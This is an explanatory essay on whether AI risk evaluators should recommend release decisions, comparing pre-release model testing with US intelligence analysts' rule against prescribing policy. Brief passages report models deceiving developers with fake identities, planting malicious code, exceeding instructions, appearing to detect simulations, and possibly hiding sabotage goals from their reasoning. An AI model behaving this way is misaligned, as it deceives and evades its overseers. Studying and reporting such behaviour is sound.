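# Whether AI risk evaluators should recommend decisions or only report findings

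## Who tests advanced AI models and who decides on their release

An AI risk evaluation tests an AI system, or reviews the evidence about one, to establish what harm the system could do. Most evaluations concern the large general-purpose models that a few companies build, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models write software, answer specialist questions in biology and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Criminals can use the same abilities, and a model sometimes takes actions that nobody authorised. A company's own staff therefore test a new model before its release, and government institutes and independent organisations often test it too.

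An evaluator, here, is any person or body that tests a model or reviews the evidence. A finding is what the evaluator measured or observed, along with the method and the uncertainty. The release decision belongs to whoever has the power to release or stop the model, which is rarely the evaluator. An evaluator can also make a release recommendation, which advises the decision-maker to release, delay, restrict or withhold the model. Evaluators differ over whether to make one.

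### One evaluation from access to publication

A pre-release evaluation begins when a developer gives an evaluator access to a model before the public can use it. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, access to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released the model on November 17. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the work in enough detail to follow it from start to finish.

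For ordinary users, a model like this has two layers of protection. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers block dangerous exchanges. Testing only the finished product shows how the layers perform together but little about either one, so SecureBio worked with several versions of the same model. One had the biological classifiers switched off, a "railfree" version had neither layer, and others had the full protections that customers would get.

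SecureBio gave the model difficult biology questions and long practical tasks, measured how often it refused hazardous requests and answered harmless ones, and had virologists question it manually. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the version without classifiers scored about 61%, roughly three points above OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Human experts scored 21.6%. The new model did worse than Astra on two other knowledge tests, and SecureBio concluded that biological capabilities had not taken a distinct step up. The scores exclude every question the model refused, so they measure what the model knows rather than what a member of the public could get from it.

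Companies that make DNA to order check each order for dangerous sequences, and one of SecureBio's tests measures whether a model will help someone evade those checks. Earlier OpenAI models, tested before release with their classifiers off, had refused every such request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of them. SecureBio considered this its most consequential finding. In some cases the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but SecureBio pointed out that the same help could apply to a harmful sequence.

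SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on October 30, four days after it got access and while OpenAI could still change the model. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused every request on that test even with the classifiers off. SecureBio received new launch-candidate configurations on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. On December 2, two weeks after the release, it published a summary with a link to the full technical report.

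The evaluation's effect is hard to judge. The versions with full protections had refused these requests throughout, so the weakness would have mattered only if someone got past the classifiers or if OpenAI turned them off for a trusted customer. It is also unclear from the dates whether OpenAI would have found and fixed the problem by itself. But the case fairly illustrates what an outside evaluator does when the arrangement works, which is to report something specific to people who can act on it, while there is still time. SecureBio kept control of its methods, though OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full abilities. SecureBio also checked its own conduct against AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments.

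### The kinds of evaluator

Much of the testing happens inside the company. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 it published a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers, among much else, attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, its honesty with users about failed work, and whether it obeys restrictions when they get in the way of a task. Internal teams also test models that have not left the building. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation before internal use, a check that stands between a new model and the company's own staff. (Alignment, in this setting, means that a model does what its developers and users intend.)

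The developer also writes the standard its team tests against. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts results by whether a model reaches the "High" or "Critical" level of capability, as defined by OpenAI, in areas such as biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Britain set up the first, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, and ten other countries have since created similar organisations. They credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes two evaluations by the institute, one of the model's alignment and one of how well people can monitor what it is doing.

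Institutes continue testing models after launch. On September 28, more than three weeks after the date on that card, the British institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that in these simulations the model created fake identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source software projects. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, responded that the model's reasoning on this point was uncertain and that it had also attacked targets it described as real.

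Third-party evaluators, such as SecureBio, are part of neither the developer nor the government. Apollo Research, which also contributed to the GPT-6 Astra card, tests models mainly for deception and hidden goals. METR measures how well models work on their own and the resulting risks. These organisations depend on developers for early access, and a later section covers the dispute over whether this affects what they write.

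Some evaluators judge the developer's written argument that a model is safe enough, rather than testing the model themselves. In 2025, METR did this with a pilot report in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, assessed the risk that its models would sabotage work done with them. This kind of review is less like measurement than testing is, because the reviewer gives an opinion of the developer's reasoning.

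The *International AI Safety Report* is a larger review, covering published evidence on general-purpose AI as a whole. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, with an advisory panel from 30 countries and several international organisations. According to a notice at the front, neither the report nor the panel, which gave only technical feedback, endorses "any particular policy or regulatory approach" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

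### What governments may require

In Britain, developers decide whether to release their models. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within government and is not a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in mid-November 2026 that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, sees it in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

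This may change soon. On October 12 the government announced a package of AI security measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), and Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reported that the package would include changes to legislation. Later that month the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This would give ministers power over access, but would not by itself let them control release. On November 18, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed ten gaps in British arrangements,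 including the lack of statutory powers for model access and, separately, a "Power to stop".

Ministers do listen to the institute. Its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on November 29, and he read parts of the letter to MPs the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The directors warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that the methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). These judgments concern the whole field, and the prime minister currently has no statutory say over any single launch.

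The United States has a formal arrangement for early access, which is also voluntary. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, deals mostly with cyber defence. One section gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models cross it.

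The agencies' other task was to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days. Under the order, this period ends when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", meaning outside organisations that get it early. News reports sometimes describe it as 30 days before release, but the public launch can come later. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that gives a week's access is within the terms.

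The order gives no agency a veto over releases, and it expressly rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. It lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate" but does not instruct them to advise on whether a model should be released. The closest it comes to giving the government a say in a release is a provision for developers and officials to choose the early partners together.

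The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, puts special duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class presumed to include any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. These companies must evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these duties through a department called the AI Office. Articles 91 to 93 let the Commission demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code. They also let it request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that does not comply with such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 2024 text set August 2, 2026 as the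 start date for these enforcement powers.

Even so, the Act does not require a company to get approval from the AI Office before putting a general-purpose model on the market. The Commission may order an evaluation when a company's documents are not enough to judge whether it has met its duties, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from a scientific panel that the Act establishes. So in Europe too the developer makes the first decision on release, but there a public authority can compel access to the model and act on what it finds.

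### OpenAI's halt of September 2026

The clearest recent case of a developer deciding against a release came on September 28, 2026, when OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Accounts differ on what it decided. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story, called it a delay. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, followed the Wall Street Journal in reporting that the company had cancelled a launch expected in October. CBS News, in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, wrote that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model. Jackson reported that OpenAI meant to drop this model but build later ones on the same base, which makes the accounts easier to reconcile.

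Beaumont attributes the concerns about the model to OpenAI's own researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", having become more persistent in completing tasks when the company also had to prevent unauthorised behaviour. According to Jackson, the model had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone than its predecessors to deceive and to exceed its instructions.

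OpenAI also made the decision. Jackson calls it "seemingly unilateral", and neither Beaumont nor Jackson names an outside body that advised on it, though one may have done so privately. The British institute's report on unsanctioned attacks came out on the same day, but it concerned GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, and was not advice on this decision.

Several scientists welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout of a model but were uneasy that the company had released few of the findings behind it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight and a way to determine how the company had reached its decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, agreed that OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but noted that the information released so far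 did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

SecureBio's work seven weeks later shows the opposite difficulty. A refusal rate of 2.1% with the classifiers off is a precise finding, but a reader without training in biosecurity would not know whether it is a reason to postpone a launch. SecureBio could have reported only the number, or it could have written that the weakness was serious, that OpenAI should repair it, or that OpenAI should not release the model until it had. OpenAI would have held the release decision in every case. The following sections therefore cover only what the evaluator's report should contain, given that someone else decides.

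## The rule that intelligence analysts inform but do not prescribe

Intelligence agencies had to decide what an expert's report should contain long before anyone tested AI models. Intelligence analysts study foreign governments and armed groups and write assessments for the officials who set policy towards them. Under a convention that dates to the 1940s in the United States, analysts may describe, explain and forecast but may not tell those officials what to do. Practitioners have argued about the convention ever since, and they have kept a fairly good record of what happened when analysts were too involved in policy or too detached from it.

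### Kent's rule and Kendall's reply

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, gave the convention its classic form in *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949). He had worked in the research branch of the Office of Strategic Services, the US intelligence agency during the Second World War. After the war the branch moved to the State Department, which scattered its researchers among the regional policy bureaus, and Kent resigned over this in 1946. Jack Davis, a CIA analyst who had once worked under Kent, recounts this history in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, an article the CIA published in 1992.

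Kent wanted analysts to supply expert knowledge of the world abroad, and policymakers, who understood American politics, to use it to make policy. Analysts would not set objectives, draft policy or run operations. They would point out the "stubborn fact" that a policymaker was neglecting and, if asked, would "analyze alternative courses without indicating choice". Even in its original form, the rule let analysts discuss options as long as they did not pick one.

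The harder problem was how close analysts should be to policymakers. Analysts who are too distant do not know what their readers need, and Kent considered unused intelligence worthless, but those who are too close start to share a policy office's "slant" or "line". Kent thought excessive distance the greater danger, yet he still opposed putting analysts inside policy offices. A boss with operations to run might waste analysts on trivial questions or use them as extra staff, though good management could deal with much of that. But he knew of no way to stop analysts from bending their conclusions to fit what the boss hoped or feared. His compromise was to keep the two organisations separate and have each learn how the other worked.

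Willmoore Kendall, a political philosopher who had briefly run Latin American analysis at the new CIA and its predecessor, reviewed Kent's book in the July 1949 issue of *World Politics*. His review, "The Function of Intelligence", criticized what he saw as an obsession with prediction. He complained that Kent treated the future as "a tape all printed up inside a machine" and the analyst's job as reading it out. Kendall wanted an analyst to list the factors that would decide whether Charles de Gaulle came to power, for example, and explain how outsiders could influence each one, rather than predict that he would come to power in six months.

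Kendall also objected that intelligence reports never considered any American policy except the current one, because alternatives counted as a domestic matter. Analysts had to stop their research at the US border, even when the question they were studying crossed it. He thought Kent's analysts served mid-level planners when they should have been informing the "politically responsible" laymen who made the large decisions, among whom he counted leaders of Congress.

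It is not entirely clear how far Kendall wanted analysts to go. Davis reads him as wanting wise advisers inside the policy process, as concerned with solutions as with problems, rather like the senior staff of the later National Security Council. But the de Gaulle example is a conditional forecast, organised around what the reader can change, and contains no recommendation. Kent's phrase about alternative courses arguably already allows such a forecast. On this point, Kent and Kendall differed mainly over whether analysts should wait to be asked. Davis found little evidence that they ever debated it. Some contemporaries thought Kendall's mixing of roles "irresponsible".

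### How CIA practice moved towards opportunity analysis

Kent returned to government in 1950 and ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967. President Eisenhower's methods suited Kent's doctrine well, because the National Security Council met on a schedule and its briefing books regularly took account of the CIA's estimates. President Kennedy worked more informally, and analysis often arrived too late to matter. Ray Cline, who headed the CIA's analytic directorate in the 1960s, compared Eisenhower's system to American football, in which each huddle included a play for the analysts, and Kennedy's to basketball, where the players never stop moving.

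During these years Kent talked less about seeking guidance and more about independence. He warned a colleague that analysts who spent time "downtown" with policy officials would become advocates and "serve power rather than truth". In a 1965 essay, "Estimates and Influence", he imagined granting analysts three wishes: to know everything, to be believed, and to have a good influence on policy. He argued that analysts who put influence first would become an unwanted extra voice in the policy debate, while those who worked at knowledge and credibility might gain influence as a result.

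Kent's emphasis changed again after he retired. *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (Davis, 2003) draws on his pencilled notes for lectures he gave to trainee analysts in the early 1970s. In these notes, a warning is incomplete until the recipient "hears, believes, and acts", although acting could mean only calling colleagues together to discuss it. Kent thought that warnings often failed because analysts and policymakers were too far apart and mistrusted each other, with some reason. Analysts dread missing an event, so they warn too often, and policymakers know this. Kent considered it dishonest and imprudent for analysts to get through to policymakers by pushing a conclusion beyond the evidence. His main remedy was more conversation between them. He saw the opposite problem when they judged an adversary's intentions, because both could share an assumption so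 completely that neither noticed the evidence against it.

The CIA, meanwhile, was moving toward Kendall's position, though most people there had not read him. Robert Gates, who ran its analysis from 1982 to 1986, complained that his analysts understood every government except their own. He wanted them to spell out in each assessment what their conclusions implied for American policy. Davis was teaching a course for experienced CIA analysts at the time, and his students regularly invoked Kent's name to resist Gates's demands.

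Outside reviewers mostly sided with Gates. *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis 2002) covers several reviews from the 1990s, including one by a commission under former defense secretary Harold Brown. The commission accepted that closer contact with policymakers could compromise analysts' objectivity but thought irrelevance was the greater risk. A Council on Foreign Relations task force largely agreed.

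Opportunity analysis, also called action analysis, grew out of this. It identifies openings for the United States to advance its interests, the vulnerabilities of foreign leaders and movements, the factors the United States can influence, and the likely results of particular American actions. Douglas MacEachin, who ran CIA analysis from 1993 to 1995, compared the analyst to a football scout, whose job is to study the opponent's strengths and weaknesses so that the coach can plan, not to forecast the score.

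In *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (2003), Davis also argued that analysts should identify plausible initiatives and weigh their benefits and drawbacks, but leave policymakers to choose among them and answer for the choice. For a contentious issue, he suggested that a unit write one paper each week giving its overall judgment, several on tactical dangers and opportunities, and one exploring an alternative view. Policymakers would then get practical help and still know what the analysts believed.

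An analyst who shows that one of three options is better on every count has in effect recommended it, even without using the word. The rule matters when the options involve a trade-off, such as a lower risk of war against a loss of influence, because the analyst then leaves the weighing to someone else. In 1992 Davis suggested that analysts could join a policy office for a week, or even a day, to help draft policy, so long as nobody presented the result as an intelligence assessment. On that approach, the rule limits what an intelligence assessment can contain, but the analyst can still give policy advice in another capacity.

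### What Directive 203 requires

The current written standard is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. The directive carries out a 2004 law that Congress passed after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons. In *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026), Marchio, who led a rewrite of the directive in 2014, traces many of the reforms that followed the law to experiments in the 1970s.

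Under the directive, policy advocacy must not distort or shape an assessment, and a policy preference must not influence an analyst's judgments. These rules require objectivity, but nothing in the directive forbids analysts from making recommendations.

The prohibition appears on the agencies' official web page about the standards, *IC Analytic Standards*: "The IC [intelligence community] does not make policy recommendations." That sentence describes the agencies' role and is not one of the standards. An assessment written to argue for a policy would presumably breach the directive too. A recommendation that followed from an impartial comparison of options might not, though an analyst who made one would still be stepping outside the stated role.

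The directive also requires analysts to do several things that an evaluator who reported only test results would not. They must address the implications of their work and the "factors affecting opportunities for action", which is close to what Kendall wanted. They must express likelihood on a fixed scale, where "unlikely" means 20 to 45% and "very likely" means 80 to 95%. They must separate evidence from assumptions and judgments, and they may not avoid a difficult judgment to reduce the chance of being wrong. The intelligence rule therefore supports evaluators who make risk judgments, meaning conclusions about how likely and how severe a harm is, but not evaluators who want to report only test scores.

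### The reasons for the rule, and the objections

Kent and later writers had at least four reasons for keeping analysts away from recommendations, and each can fail without the others.

One reason for the rule is that advocacy can bias the analyst. The result is usually called politicization, the bending of analysis to fit a policy preference, whether the analyst's or the policymaker's. *The Use and Abuse of Intelligence in the Public Square* (Warner, 2019) describes a case in which the analysts' own preferences seem to have biased their work. From 1965 to 1970, CIA economists insisted that Cambodia's ruler, Prince Sihanouk, would not let North Vietnam ship arms through the port of Sihanoukville. They held to this as contrary evidence accumulated, and gave way only after the officers who had deposed Sihanouk supplied proof. According to a later CIA history based on interviews with surviving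 participants, some of them had believed that the American military wanted to expand the war into Cambodia and had been determined not to give it an excuse.

The case shows that a policy preference can corrupt analysis, but it does not clearly support a ban on recommendations. The economists were writing about shipping, and their preference biased the finding in a way readers could not see. If they had openly said that they opposed an attack on Cambodia, readers would at least have known to be wary.

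Pillar, who spent 28 years at the CIA, argues in *The Perils of Politicization* (2010) that when analysts bend their work, it is usually because they work for policymakers and know what policymakers want to hear, and seldom to suit their own opinions. Open pressure is uncommon and often fails, but knowing what policymakers want is usually enough to sway analysts, because the evidence on most intelligence questions is too weak to rule out the preferred answer. In August 1964, analysts at the National Security Agency had to decide from ambiguous intercepts whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. One of the agency's historians later called the question an "analytic coin toss". President Johnson's administration wanted to declare that there had been an attack, and the analysts reported one. Later research suggests that they were wrong.

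Bias of this sort can also enter through wording and definitions. In a disputed estimate of Communist forces in Vietnam, the CIA agreed to leave certain militias out of the total, which kept the headline figure below the number that the military command was determined not to exceed. The footnotes and back pages gave a fuller account. Managers also question unwelcome drafts harder than welcome ones, and officials can skew an agency's whole output by asking repeatedly about one subject. A ban on recommendations would not prevent any of this. Pillar proposes loosening the organisational tie between analysts and policymakers or making intelligence services also answer to the legislature, and he concedes that both have drawbacks.

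Richard Betts, a political scientist whose view Warner summarises, draws the line differently. He insists that policy preferences must never determine a judgment, but he sees nothing wrong with presenting it in a way that engages a policymaker's concerns, even if critics call that politicization. An analyst could follow this rule by settling the judgment first and only then asking what it means for policy.

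Another reason for the rule, given in Kent's 1965 essay, is that policymakers discount advocates. In *Will Team Trump Politicize Intelligence?*, Joshua Rovner similarly expects agencies that join public debates to become "just another bureaucratic player". His example is John Brennan, whose public support for the Iran nuclear deal as CIA director did not help the agency's claim to be impartial. The example only partly supports the rule, because a director publicly backing a policy is different from an analyst adding a recommendation to a confidential report.

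Analysts who keep to the rule also come under suspicion. According to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon believed that the CIA's experts were liberals who hid their policy preferences behind a show of objectivity. Davis mentions a senior official who complained that any assessment exposing a flaw in an administration initiative amounted to policymaking, because Congress could use it to refuse funding. Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence* summarises a more general explanation from the political scientist Robert Jervis, that presidents of every political stripe have trouble with their analysts because presidents are trying to lead with confidence in an ambiguous world. If Jervis is right, unwelcome findings are enough to cause friction, and analysts cannot end it by withholding advice. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, describes a campaign of firings and revoked security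 clearances from which American intelligence staff are learning to keep silent, even though they already work under the rule. A later section covers experiments that test more directly whether giving advice reduces trust in an expert.

The democratic argument is that elected officials must be responsible for the decision. At a National Security Council meeting in June 1969, Nixon told the intelligence officers present to separate facts from opinions, since he was "the only one who has to run". Officials have also told analysts that when a judgment turns out badly, the President blames the policymaker who relied on it. Kent acknowledged that analysts are less exposed to the consequences when he joked that the Light Brigade's intelligence officer had probably survived the charge.

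But advice does not take a decision away from anyone. Pielke (2025), in *The Politicization of Intelligence, Part 2*, quotes a definition that separates the intelligence function from an "advisory function, which recommends policy". A president who hears recommendations from generals or cabinet members still makes the choice. The democratic argument shows that analysts should not decide, but it needs the arguments about bias and trust to show that they should not advise. Owning a decision can also mean little, since an official who ignores the analysts still owns the decision without having used what they know. Rovner (2012), in a policy brief on Iraq and intelligence, treats neglect as a failure alongside politicization.

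*What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?* (Brown, 2020) questions whether analysts need professional distance at all. Brown, a former intelligence officer, points to doctors and lawyers, who work closely with their clients and still give them bad news. As he puts it, "Objectivity is not the same thing as neutrality." The comparison is partly sound, since a doctor can recommend an operation and leave the patient free to refuse. It fits less well when several officials with opposed aims read the same report, because the analyst then has no single client whose interests could guide the advice.

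The remaining argument for the rule is that analysts don't know enough to prescribe. Kent's analysts knew foreign countries, but they did not know a policy's drawbacks at home or what else the government might do. Warner similarly argues that the wisdom of policy goals is largely outside the competence of intelligence. Kendall had already given the best answer in 1949, when he argued that much of this ignorance comes from the rule itself. If analysts may not study their own government's options, they will not understand them, and Gates's complaint three decades later suggests that this is roughly what happened.

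Brown offers the Cuban missile crisis as proof that separating analysts from policy does harm. In September 1962 Kent's office judged it highly unlikely that the Soviet Union would put offensive missiles in Cuba. Brown argues that the analysts were too independent of the policy process to see how threatening American policy, including new missiles in Turkey, looked from Moscow. Kent drew the opposite lesson in his lecture notes, where he used the estimate as an example of analysts and policymakers thinking too much alike. Four of the government's leading experts on the Soviet Union admitted to him afterwards that they had believed the estimate. Pillar adds that the officials who approved it knew the Kennedy administration would not have welcomed a different answer. All three accounts could be partly true. The case can support either more or less distance between analysts and policymakers,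 so it is not much help in deciding how much there should be.

### What changes when the reader makes the product

An intelligence analyst reports to one government about another, which tries to hide the facts, never receives the report and has no say in the decision that follows. In an AI evaluation, the developer often supplies the model, comments on the testing, reads the report first and decides whether to release the model.

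This strengthens the worry about bias, particularly in Pillar's version. A company preparing a launch wants it to go ahead, and everyone testing the model knows that. The company's own testers work for the people who want the launch, and third-party evaluators need the company's permission to see the next model early. Evaluation also involves many choices with no clearly correct answer, such as which tests to run, how hard to push the model and which result to put first. An unspoken preference can influence these choices whether or not the report ends with a recommendation. The bias can also run the other way. An evaluator who thinks the industry is moving too fast faces the same temptation as the Sihanoukville economists.

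Most intelligence assessments stay secret, while SecureBio and the British AI Security Institute publish at least some of their results. Lawfare's *The Danger of Politicized Intelligence after a Nuclear Deal* argued that using intelligence publicly to build support for the Iran agreement would tempt officials to pressure the agencies, and the agencies to write "mushy conclusions useful to no one". An evaluator who expects the developer to quote the report at a launch has a similar reason to write blandly.

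On the other hand, the freedom to publish solves a problem that Pillar thinks intelligence services cannot escape. Officials quote an agency's facts to support a policy, and the agency cannot publicly dispute their conclusion. When Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations Security Council, the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, sat directly behind him in view of the cameras. A developer can give a launch some of the same authority by citing outside tests in its system card. If the evaluator has said nothing about release, readers may take its silence for approval. A third-party evaluator can correct them if its agreement with the developer allows it to speak.

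The premise that readers discount advocates therefore depends on who is reading. Davis wrote that intelligence analysts have "no alternative market for their wares", but policymakers cannot easily replace them either. A developer can invite a different evaluator next time. This makes the premise stronger for a private report to the company, because an evaluator whose recommendation annoys the reader could lose its access as well as its influence. Customers and legislators who read a published report are not defending a decision to launch, and some of them may find a set of scores useless without advice.

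AI evaluators are only partly like intelligence analysts in what they know. SecureBio studied biological risk and had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its final report. OpenAI also had results on cybersecurity and on the model's conduct, and was better placed to know the downsides of a delay. An evaluator with a narrow remit has good reason to hesitate before advising on the whole release. But the main options are few, and a cooperative developer can explain its plans to the evaluator, which a hostile state would never do for an analyst.

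Opportunity analysis transfers quite easily to AI risk evaluation. For example, after SecureBio found a DNA-screening weakness in an early version of the model, an options paper could have estimated the remaining risk under three plans: releasing that version with the classifiers on for everyone, releasing it with them off for trusted customers, and repairing the model before release. Kent's 1949 rule would have allowed such a paper as long as OpenAI had asked for it.

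The democratic premise is the one that applies least well to AI evaluation. Nixon could claim the final word because voters could remove him, but nobody elected the executives who decide whether to release a model. A third-party evaluator who withholds recommendations out of respect for their authority is deferring to a legal right to run a business, which is a much weaker reason than a democratic mandate.

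Safety institutes are in a different position because they belong to the government. If the British institute advised against a launch, the company might take this as an order from the state, even though the institute cannot give orders. This is a reason for ministers, who answer to Parliament, to read the institute's findings and give such advice themselves. The European Union is closer to the arrangement Kent had in mind, because independent experts can report to the Commission, a public authority, which then decides whether to act.

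## What an evaluator can say, from a measurement to a release recommendation

Kent divided the work between analysts, who assess, and policymakers, who choose. Much of what AI evaluators do falls in between. They check whether a model has crossed a threshold in the developer's safety policy, tell the developer how to improve its tests, and give opinions on how much danger remains. It is hard to discuss whether evaluators should "make recommendations" without first separating these activities.

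### Six outputs for one invented model

Suppose a company has built a model called Heron, which is good at breaking into computer networks, and asks an outside evaluator to test it before launch. The evaluator switches off Heron's protections and lets it attack 40 simulated company networks. The company's safety policy classes a model as "high-risk" if it takes over at least a quarter of the networks in this test.

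| Output | Definition | Example for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | What the evaluator measured or observed, with the method and the uncertainty | "With its protections off and ten attempts per network, Heron took over 12 of 40 networks. Nobody was defending them." |
| Risk judgment | A conclusion about how likely and how severe a harm is | "In the year after release, Heron would probably help criminals with little training break into hundreds of small firms." |
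| Verdict against a standard | A statement that a system does or does not meet a criterion that someone else set | "Heron is high-risk under the company's policy." |
| Recommendation on safeguards or methods | Advice to change a test, a protection or a process | "Repeat the test on defended networks, and check the identity of anyone who asks for attack code." |
| Release recommendation | Advice to release, delay, restrict or withhold the model | "Do not release Heron until the identity checks are working." |
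| Release decision | The choice itself | The chief executive releases Heron to 200 vetted customers. |

To get from the finding to a risk judgment, the evaluator has to estimate how much harder real networks are than simulated ones, how many criminals would try to use Heron, how often its protections would stop them, and whether they could get the same help from a rival's model. The test measured none of this, so two evaluators could agree on the results for the 12 networks and still differ by a factor of ten in their estimates of the harm.

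A verdict can take less judgment than that. The evaluator compares 12 out of 40, or 30%, with the policy's threshold of a quarter, and doesn't have to judge how much Heron would help criminals. But the verdict depends on how the standard is worded. If the 40 networks are a random sample from a larger population, the 95% confidence interval for Heron's success rate across that population runs from about 18% to 45%. Heron therefore clearly meets a standard based on its score on this test, but may or may not meet one based on its underlying ability. And if the policy had defined "high-risk" as giving substantial help to criminals, the evaluator would have had to make the whole risk judgment before reaching a verdict.

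It also matters that someone else set the criterion. An evaluator who invents a limit and then announces that Heron exceeds it is giving its own view of how much risk is too much. (The next section deals with how thresholds are set.)

If the evaluator advises adding identity checks, the company can still decide when to launch. It could agree that the checks are worth having, schedule them for the spring and launch now without going against the advice. Adding "before release" turns the advice into a release recommendation, because the evaluator is now claiming that the risk of launching without the checks outweighs the downsides of waiting. To defend that claim, the evaluator needs some idea of what would be lost in a delay and what Heron is useful for, including how many security teams would use it to find holes in their own networks. "Do not release Heron" would be a go/no-go judgment, which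 needs the same defence but tells the company less about what to change.

The release decision is an act by the chief executive, who can base it on information the evaluator never saw and can choose an option nobody recommended, such as the sale to vetted customers. If the company had to obey the evaluator's "no", the evaluator would be making part of the release decision, even if it called the "no" a recommendation in its report.

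### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published several reviews of Anthropic's judgments about the risks of its own models. The first covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), which was a trial run for duties that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose. They considered actions such as hiding weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of later models, and concluded that the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible.

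METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades the evidence and reasoning for each claim in this argument and records whether METR agreed. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR agreed with the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main objection was that the model might have learned to act on bad goals without writing them out in its reasoning, so Anthropic's tests could miss them. METR thought this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

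The review also changed the report. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor. METR also advised Anthropic to document incidents more thoroughly, build harder tests and explore removing discussions of scheming from its training data. It did not advise Anthropic on whether to keep selling the models.

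In March 2026, METR reviewed the case for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it considered several supporting claims weak and pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

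In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic's evidence did not support this conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of the model, but the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and the company had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on this evidence alone, but accepted it because of what had emerged since the model's launch, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field.

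Both judgments drew on events after the release. An evaluator reviewing Opus 4.6 the day before its launch would have had to rely more on arguments that METR found weak, and might have reached a different view. The sentence "METR agrees that the risk is very low" is accurate for both reviews, but it omits that METR's reasons partly differed from Anthropic's.

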